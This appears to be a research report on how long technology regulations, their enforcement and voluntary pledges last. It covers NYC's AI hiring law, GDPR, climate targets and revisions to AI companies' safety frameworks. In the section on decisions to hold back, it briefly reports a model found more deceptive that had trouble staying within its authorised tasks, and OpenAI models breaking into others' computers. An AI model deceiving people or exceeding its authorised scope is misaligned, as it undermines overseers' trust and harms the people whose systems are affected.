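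In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the 52-year-old ban on civilian supersonic flight over land within 180 days and set a noise limit instead. Because the ban is a regulation, it ends only when the FAA changes the text. The order followed lobbying by companies that stood to gain and a change in technology. The Oklahoma City finding that people dislike loud booms still stands, and a noise limit is consistent with it because only quiet aircraft would be allowed to fly over them.

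### Why these histories do not belong in the rates

Each of the three cases is well known partly because somebody eventually relaxed the rule, so they are a biased sample. Adding them to the nuclear moratoria as three more failures would raise the hazard from 0.9% to 1.2% a year, an increase of a third that would come entirely from choosing cases by their outcomes. A proper count would need every limit that Britain placed on vehicles, or every condition that NIH attached to its grants, and nobody has compiled either list.

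It is also unclear when each rule ended. The Locomotive Acts lasted 13 years if measured by the red flag requirement and 31 if measured by the restrictions on light cars, and they still applied to heavy steam engines after that. The recombinant DNA guidelines lasted two and a half years in their original form, or nearly half a century if revised versions count.

The histories are more useful for identifying conditions that can lead to a rule's reversal. A rule based on a testable fear can be relaxed quickly if the tests go well, as happened at NIH. A rule that defines its target by a physical feature, such as being a "locomotive" or flying faster than sound, may be challenged when a new product has the feature but doesn't cause the harm. A rule that nobody has a reason to break can last for decades, then become vulnerable within a few years of someone wanting to break it. The seat-belt interlock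 had no such quiet period because it annoyed drivers from the start.

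## How often do rules stay on the books without being enforced?

Nobody has measured how often technology rules go unenforced, so non-enforcement has no base rate like those for revocation and repeal. Figures exist for single laws, and some are very low. In a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools, 5% of the sampled employers had posted the audit that the law requires of firms using such tools. Under the EU's main privacy law, about 1.3% of cases end in a fine. Neither figure is a rate of non-enforcement, because nobody knows how many of the employers or cases involved a breach.

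### How a law goes unenforced

Sometimes a legislature gives an agency a new duty but no money or staff to carry it out. Other agencies wait for complaints, which may never come if the people harmed can't tell that anyone broke the rule. Some laws let firms judge whether they are covered, so a firm can decide it isn't covered and do nothing. Officials can also choose not to act.

Repeal statistics don't capture non-enforcement because the legal text stays the same, and other records capture only part of it. Budget documents show staff shortages, and a president may announce in an executive order that a statute will not be enforced. But a firm's decision that a law does not apply to it usually stays in the firm's own files, and there is no record of complaints that nobody made.

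### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 became law at the end of 2021 and took effect in July 2023 after two postponements. It covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

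The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it does not stop an employer from posting a low ratio and continuing to use the tool.

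For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in late 2023 as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

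Wright and colleagues do not accuse the other employers of breaking the law. An employer may have posted nothing because it used no such tool, decided the law did not cover its tool, or kept its audit private. Coverage depends partly on how much weight the employer gives the software's score, so two employers with the same software can have different duties. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had chosen not to use these tools for New York jobs, an effect of the law that a count of audits would not show.

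Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, which could help someone suing for discrimination. An employer that posts nothing risks at most $547,500 a year in fines for a single continuing violation ($1,500 × 365), and if it put its chance of a fine at 1%, it would expect to lose less than $5,500. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

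The count was still low in November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 44 reports by then, covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure violations either.

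In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". Auditors had phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer. Six months earlier, the department's commissioner had told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Because most of the test calls never reached the department, the lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying. Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in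 AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Some companies may account for several of the 17, so the share of companies at fault is unknown. The check covered only companies that had posted an audit.

Sources disagree about whether the city could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state's auditors concluded the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. The department cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part.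 It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible violations the auditors had found.

Enforcement may now increase without any change to the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Officials who want to use an unenforced law can do so without the new vote that restoring a repealed law would require.

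### The TikTok statute

In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's US business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. TikTok went dark for several hours before President Trump signed an order on his first day in office to keep it running, according to Fortune (2026). In the order, he paused enforcement for 75 days and told the attorney general to send companies letters promising not to prosecute them for bringing the app back, according to the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*.

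The statute let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well advanced. Trump instead signed five orders that together paused enforcement for a year.

| Order signed | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

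The last order also approved a deal as a "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale the law required. The deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the pause ended. Oracle and two investment firms, Silver Lake and the Emirati company MGX, now manage the US business, and ByteDance keeps 19.9% of it (PolitiFact). ByteDance also still runs TikTok's US e-commerce, advertising and marketing. ABC 17 News reported continuing doubts about whether the deal addresses the security concerns behind the law.

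It is debatable whether the law failed. ByteDance gave up majority ownership, which it might never have done without the threat of a ban, and the pauses gave the parties to the deal time to agree. But the ban had almost no effect for a year after its deadline, and the president decided both when to enforce it and whether the final deal was good enough. Nobody else could intervene, and a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee describes enforcement as the executive branch's exclusive authority. The statute would still look unusually secure in a dataset of repeals, since both parties voted for it and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously.

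### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018 and is enforced by national authorities. If a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country where it has its main EU office leads the case. Ireland therefore handles many of the largest cases, including those against Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Other authorities can object to a draft decision, and if they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, settles the dispute.

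Data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year under the GDPR and have opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative, according to a 2024 European Commission report (summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?*). The Commission also counted over 6,680 fines, worth €4.2 billion in total (PPC Land's *GDPR report*). noyb, an Austrian campaign group that brings privacy cases, found in *Data Protection Day* (2025) that 1.3% of cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. The Commission's figures imply a similar rate of about 1.2%, assuming 100,000 complaints a year for about five and a half years.

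Annual GDPR fines rose from an average of about €770 million up to the end of 2023, by noyb's total, to about €1.2 billion in both 2024 and 2025. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026) puts the total by January 2026 at €7.1 billion, of which Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion (57%). In 2025, authorities started 1,299 procedures under the system for sharing cross-border cases, and 572 led to final decisions (EDPB (2026)).

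Campaigners blame weak will for the low share of fines. noyb points out that the Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) that enforcement against large technology companies is "largely paralysed". It found that 64% of the 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases by late 2022 were only reprimands. It also found that Ireland's peers had overruled 75% of its decisions in these cases and demanded tougher action. Ireland closed 83% of the cross-border complaints it received with an "amicable resolution", according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*.

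Complaints and investigations have become more numerous and more legally and technically complex, according to EDPB (2023). The authorities told the Commission that they lacked specialists in new technologies and that trivial complaints took up too much of their staff's time (A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes second report on application of GDPR*).

The 1.3% figure is weak evidence that rules go unenforced, because some complaints have no merit and others end in a settlement or an order to change a practice. noyb's comparison of Spain's 378 privacy fines in 2022 with its 3.7 million speeding tickets is also weak evidence, because a speed camera can prove an offence instantly. The differences between countries are stronger evidence. Under the same law, the share of cases ending in a fine ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. Some of that gap may come from what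 each authority records as a case, but the difficulty of the cases alone is unlikely to explain a more than 200-fold difference.

The disputes over Irish decisions are the best evidence for the campaigners' view, because the other authorities were judging the same cases and wanted tougher action. But the EDPB had issued only 11 binding decisions by late 2023, so the 75% figure is based on few cases. A lack of will to enforce therefore seems a good explanation for some of the largest cases, while overload may explain more of the rest.

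### How to measure enforcement

Staff numbers and budgets are usually the first enforcement figures available. Before there are many cases to count under young laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, these figures can show whether anyone is able to enforce the rules. But the Dutch example shows that more money does not always bring more penalties, and even a large staff may be unable to assess the technology.

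The number of investigations opened is more informative, especially if it separates those prompted by complaints from those the agency started itself. This count should then be divided by the number of firms the law covers, which nobody knows for Local Law 144. The city could find out by requiring employers to declare whether they use a covered tool, and a central register of audits would save researchers from searching hundreds of websites.

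Penalties should be measured by both number and value, because the two can give different impressions. In the Commission's 2024 report, Germany had imposed the most fines under the GDPR (2,106), but Ireland's fines had the highest total value. Two cases that noyb brought against Meta account for almost €1.6 billion in fines. Appeals can also delay a penalty for years. Luxembourg's privacy authority fined Amazon in 2021, and a court rejected the company's first appeal only in March 2025.

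Time to decision has the same censoring problem as the lifespan of rules, because the slowest cases are still open. Suppose an agency receives ten complaints on the same day, closes the six simple ones after six months and still has the four hard ones open after four years. The average for closed cases is six months, which makes the agency look fast. Reporting the share of complaints decided within a fixed time avoids this problem; in this example, it is 60% within four years.

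Even if complete, these figures would not show how many firms obey the law, since a large number of fines can mean either strict officials or widespread violations. Measuring compliance requires checking firms independently, as the New York auditors did when they re-examined the 32 companies the city had reviewed. The same check on a random sample of covered employers, including those that had posted nothing, would show how often employers violate Local Law 144, which is still unknown.

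## How long do voluntary pledges last?

Companies rarely announce that they are withdrawing a voluntary pledge. They are more likely to reword it or stop mentioning it. Of about 1,000 companies with climate targets due in 2020, 31% stopped mentioning the target. The leading US online privacy schemes of the late 1990s typically lasted about four years. In AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have the safety frameworks they first published in 2023 and 2024, but all three loosened at least one commitment within 16 months.

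The terms used for laws also apply to pledges, with small changes. Withdrawing a pledge corresponds to repeal, and weakening its wording corresponds to dilution. Ignoring a pledge that is still on the company's website corresponds to non-enforcement and is just as hard to count.

### Climate targets for 2020

Corporate climate targets are unusually easy to check because most have a number and a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 companies whose emissions-cutting targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) failed, and the targets of another 320 (31%) disappeared. The remaining 633 (61%) met their targets.

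Of the 721 companies with a known outcome, 633 (88%) met their targets. The true rate is between 61%, if companies missed every target that disappeared, and 92%, if they met them all. It is probably closer to 61%, because a company that has met its target has good reason to say so.

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had a climate target for 2020 but did not mention it in its financial statements when 2020 came, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A study that checked only whether Finnair had a climate target would have found one every year.

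Companies faced few consequences for missing their emissions targets. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although the companies' media coverage and ratings had improved when they first announced the targets. There may have been no penalty simply because few people knew about the failures. Journalists mostly relied on companies to disclose their results, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, so a company that said nothing was unlikely to attract attention.

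The 61% does not measure how much the pledges achieved, because companies choose their own targets and some may have promised cuts they expected to make anyway. AI companies' safety pledges are harder to check, because few contain a number and some apply only if a model reaches a certain capability.

### Chemical safety and online privacy

The US chemical industry's main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and worker safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the programme as a response to the industry's poor public image.

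King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members of the Responsible Care programme with those of other US chemical companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members. If anything, they improved more slowly. Outsiders could not easily tell which members were following the programme's codes, so a company could benefit from its reputation without following them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

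According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited this research with a direct role in improving the programme. Responsible Care still exists, so it has outlasted many statutes. But a survival rate would not show that the programme had no measurable benefit for emissions for roughly its first decade, or that the revision that followed made it stricter.

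Privacy schemes were less durable. In the late 1990s, US companies set up several bodies to show that they could protect people's data without a new law. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) reviewed the leading efforts from 1997 to 2007, including five run mainly by industry, and found that most of the industry-run bodies had disappeared.

| Scheme | Started | What happened | Years active |
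|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group | 1997 | Closed in 2001 | 4 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | Little activity after 2001 | 3 |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 | 9 |
| Network Advertising Initiative | 1999 | Down to two members by 2003; revived in 2008 | 4 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | Closed in 2002 | 2 |

All five schemes closed or went dormant after a combined 22 years of activity, a hazard rate of 23% a year (95% range: 7% to 53%). The sample may be unrepresentative, because Gellman and Dixon were arguing for privacy legislation and picked the schemes they considered most important. But these schemes were prominent and backed by large companies, so obscure ones probably did no better.

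Even while the schemes were active, few websites had a comprehensive privacy policy. *Protecting Privacy Online*, a study that the private sector initiated as a progress report to the Federal Trade Commission, sampled 361 commercial websites. About 67% posted some privacy disclosure, but only 14% of those, or roughly 9% of all the sites, had a comprehensive policy.

Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, which published *Many Failures*, says that companies set up such schemes quickly and let them fade once the threat of regulation has passed. The dates fit this account. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a privacy law in 2000 and dropped the idea under a new chairman in 2001, and three of the five schemes had closed or gone quiet by the end of 2002. The Network Advertising Initiative revived when the commission took an interest in online advertising again. King says more generally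 that effective industry schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but that did not undo the commitments.

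Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They proceeded as follows:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, they split the one on model weights into cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.
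2. They searched each company's public documents for evidence on each indicator.
3. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator separately. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The original seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September.

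Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none scored above 67%. Some of the 11 may have had good security that they did not describe in public, and full disclosure could help an attacker. Others mostly do not develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them. Still, for each of the three indicators, at least one company published evidence of meeting it, so some disclosure was possible.

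All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The scores are therefore good evidence of which promises were convenient to keep and document. They don't show how quickly companies abandoned their promises, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. A company that scored 50% may have kept half its promises from the start and never stopped keeping them.

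Sixteen companies signed the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set the thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable, and the signers agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

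By March 2026, 12 companies worldwide had adopted frameworks of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI. So more than a year after the deadline, at most 12 of the 20 signers (60%) had kept the main promise. That is close to the 61% of companies that met their climate targets, although publishing a document is much easier than cutting emissions. Three of the 12 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published a framework by the end of the month of the summit.

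Companies are still making new pledges. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is too early to judge whether the companies have kept to it.

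### How three companies have changed their frameworks

An AI company's safety framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and which safeguards it needs once a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

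The original Anthropic policy worked through "if-then" commitments. If a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not apply them in time, it had to pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a statement that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

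The table lists the main changes to the three frameworks. A change counts as stronger if it adds a duty and weaker if it removes or loosens one, regardless of whether it was sensible. The Anthropic entries come from the company's published version log and from Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| October 2024 | Extends the interval between tests from three months to six | Weaker |
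| October 2024 | Broadens the clause that lets it relax if rivals do not take similar precautions | Weaker |
| March 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, and divides the one for automated AI research in two | Stronger |
| May 2025 | Stops requiring security against theft by sophisticated insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause | Weaker |
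| February 2026 | Turns protection against theft by hostile states into a recommendation to the whole industry | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Drops the lower threshold for automated AI research and the safety case it required | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Requires a public report on risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals | Stronger |
| February 2026 | Removes nuclear and radiological weapons and adds sabotage by AI models | Unclear |
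| April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and states that the company remains free to pause | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Lets the trust that elects most of the board request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| April 2025 | Removes persuasion from the list of tracked risks | Weaker |
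| April 2025 | Adds a clause that lets it relax if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Weaker |
| April 2025 | Adds reports on how well its safeguards work | Stronger |
| April 2025 | Replaces four levels of risk with two | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Begins another rewrite | Unclear |
| **Google DeepMind** | | |
| February 2025 | Recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability and adds a plan for deceptive models | Stronger |
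| February 2025 | Says its own compliance may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation as a risk and extends safety reviews to some internal uses | Stronger |

Nine changes made the frameworks weaker, six made them stronger and five are unclear. Those totals depend on how one divides up a revision, and they count all changes equally, though the pause commitment matters far more than the interval between tests. The types of change are more informative. Most of the additions require companies to report more or consider more risks, while most of the cuts remove something a company had to do before it could go ahead with a model.

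Anthropic first weakened its framework 13 months after publishing it, OpenAI after 16 months and Google DeepMind after nine. None of the three has withdrawn its framework in about nine years combined, but that is too short a period to rule out a yearly risk of withdrawal as high as one in three. Forecasters should expect the companies to keep their frameworks but change the contents. Anthropic says it has published nine versions in under three years, and that version 3.4 has been in force since July 2026.

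Anthropic has also disclosed some early breaches. In 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It considered the risk minimal. It responded in part by doubling the permitted interval between rounds of tests, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That may be right, but relaxing the rule also made the same breach less likely.

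Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links OpenAI's latest rewrite instead to a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early evidence that a new model called Astra was close to the framework's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. A company planning to loosen its rules would have little reason to accept that expense, so the rewrite may well strengthen them.

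### Relaxing when rivals do

All three frameworks have contained a clause that links the company's safeguards to those of its competitors, but the clauses differ in how easily a company can use them.

Anthropic's original clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader October 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection and promised stronger measures only if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

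OpenAI's 2025 clause requires the company to confirm that the risks have changed, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind said only that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and it set no conditions like OpenAI's.

These clauses make the frameworks' failures dependent on one another. Suppose three companies have similar safeguards and a fourth releases a powerful model with almost none. One of the three cites its clause and relaxes its safeguards. The other two now face two lax rivals instead of one, so they have a stronger case for relaxing theirs. If each of the three had an independent 20% chance of relaxing its safeguards in a given year, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.8% (0.2³). If one company's decision usually led the others to follow, the chance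 could be close to 20%.

Competitors can also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's current policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund also report that other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and worry that those companies may now use its revision as an excuse to weaken theirs.

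Google gave competition as a reason for dropping an older promise. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that broke international norms. On 4 February 2025, six years and eight months later, it replaced the list with a more general promise to follow international law and human rights. Senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development. Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework the same day.

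The 2018 promise did not last, even though it did not depend on what rivals did. An unconditional pledge may last longer than a conditional one because a company has to break it openly, but one case is not enough to tell whether it does.

### Decisions to hold back

Companies have also delayed or limited products when safety tests went badly. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

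This is good evidence that internal standards can stop a planned release. It is weaker evidence about published pledges, because OpenAI's framework concentrates on dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its conduct. OpenAI may have shelved the model to protect its reputation, or because customers would not want an unreliable product. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

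OpenAI's handling of the earlier GPT-6 Astra is more relevant to the framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* explains that the rating also required stronger safeguards. OpenAI could have avoided this requirement by finding reasons to give a lower rating, but it did not, and it then released the model with the extra safeguards.

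The same company's conduct looked worse in other respects that month. Basu describes a New York Times report that its leaders had dismissed their own staff's safety warnings months before OpenAI models started breaking into other organisations' computers. A framework can affect the decision to release a model without affecting everything that happens before the release.

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. In November, however, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers need to slow down.

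The 2026 pause is narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Even so, Anthropic took a costly precaution that no pledge required. The wording of a pledge is therefore a poor guide to conduct, because a company can be careful without promising to be, and one that has promised may no longer want to be careful when the time comes.

Anthropic has met some of the non-binding goals that replaced its stricter commitments. One was to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as effectively as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the system in October 2026. Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result itself, but outside scrutiny is increasing. Amodei says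 the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research and two other research groups.

### Learning from experience or avoiding the cost?

The companies' main defence is that nobody could have written a lasting framework in 2023. Anthropic (2026), explaining version 3.0, points out that language models were mostly used for chat then, but can now run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but they often don't. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests are not enough to show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials take so much time that more powerful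 models are available before the results arrive.

Anthropic also argues that one company cannot meet some of the requirements alone. It cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the government. Williams and Freund describe a further problem with a strict pause rule. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, its staff have a reason to find that the model hasn't.

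Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have understood the policy as a promise to pause regardless of what other developers did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

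Critics dispute that the promise was always conditional. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one wrote that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, which is very different from following it only if every competitor did the same. The critic added that Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy if it had meant it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

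The argument from learning works well for many of the smaller changes. A company that finds a threshold ambiguous should redefine it, and a framework that nobody had revised since 2023 would be a bad one. The argument works less well for the commitment to pause. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, whereas Anthropic dropped its commitment when it could no longer show that the danger was small. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that its reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, both of which made the promise harder to keep.

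The timing supports this reading. Anthropic kept the protections it had already built, which it says it achieved at reasonable cost, and wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. The commitment therefore changed before Anthropic had to meet it. The companies in the climate study that let their targets disappear avoided reporting a failure. Anthropic's revision had a similar effect, although Anthropic published its reasons and the change drew wide coverage.

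Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively, then became more favourable. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise that it would have broken or escaped through the clause on rivals. That seems right about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026. It also implies that the pause commitment had been weaker than its wording suggested for some time, perhaps since Anthropic broadened the clause on rivals in 2024. Anyone who relied on the text would have overestimated how long the commitment would last.

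They add that a company whose problem is that rivals won't act should campaign for rules that bind everyone. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither state sets how strict a framework must be. In November 2026 Amodei proposed national legislation that would go further, with compulsory audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

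## What has happened to US federal AI safety measures since 2023?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main federal measure on AI safety, on 20 January 2025. Of its four main parts, only the requirement that companies report large training runs clearly ended. The government still tests new models before release, and agencies still have rules for their own use of AI. The fourth part, identity checks on cloud customers, had never taken effect. The administration has since abandoned one chip export rule, loosened another and set up a voluntary testing scheme. Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws, despite several attempts.

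### The parts of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It contained 150 requirements, mostly instructions to federal agencies, and lasted one year and 82 days, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article. President Trump's revocation of the order did not cancel the actions agencies had already taken under it. Three days after the revocation, he signed another order telling officials to review those actions and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy.

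The reporting duty was the order's most direct demand on AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. From late January 2024, a company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It also had to report its safety test results and how it protected the model's weights. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office, and the reporting duty ended with the order.

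*Three Calls* argues that the threshold never applied to any model before the revocation. That may be true of released models, but the reporting requirement also covered planned or ongoing training. The requirement's value is hard to judge because the reports were confidential.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the government's standards agency, to study the risks of advanced AI and test new models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their models before release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

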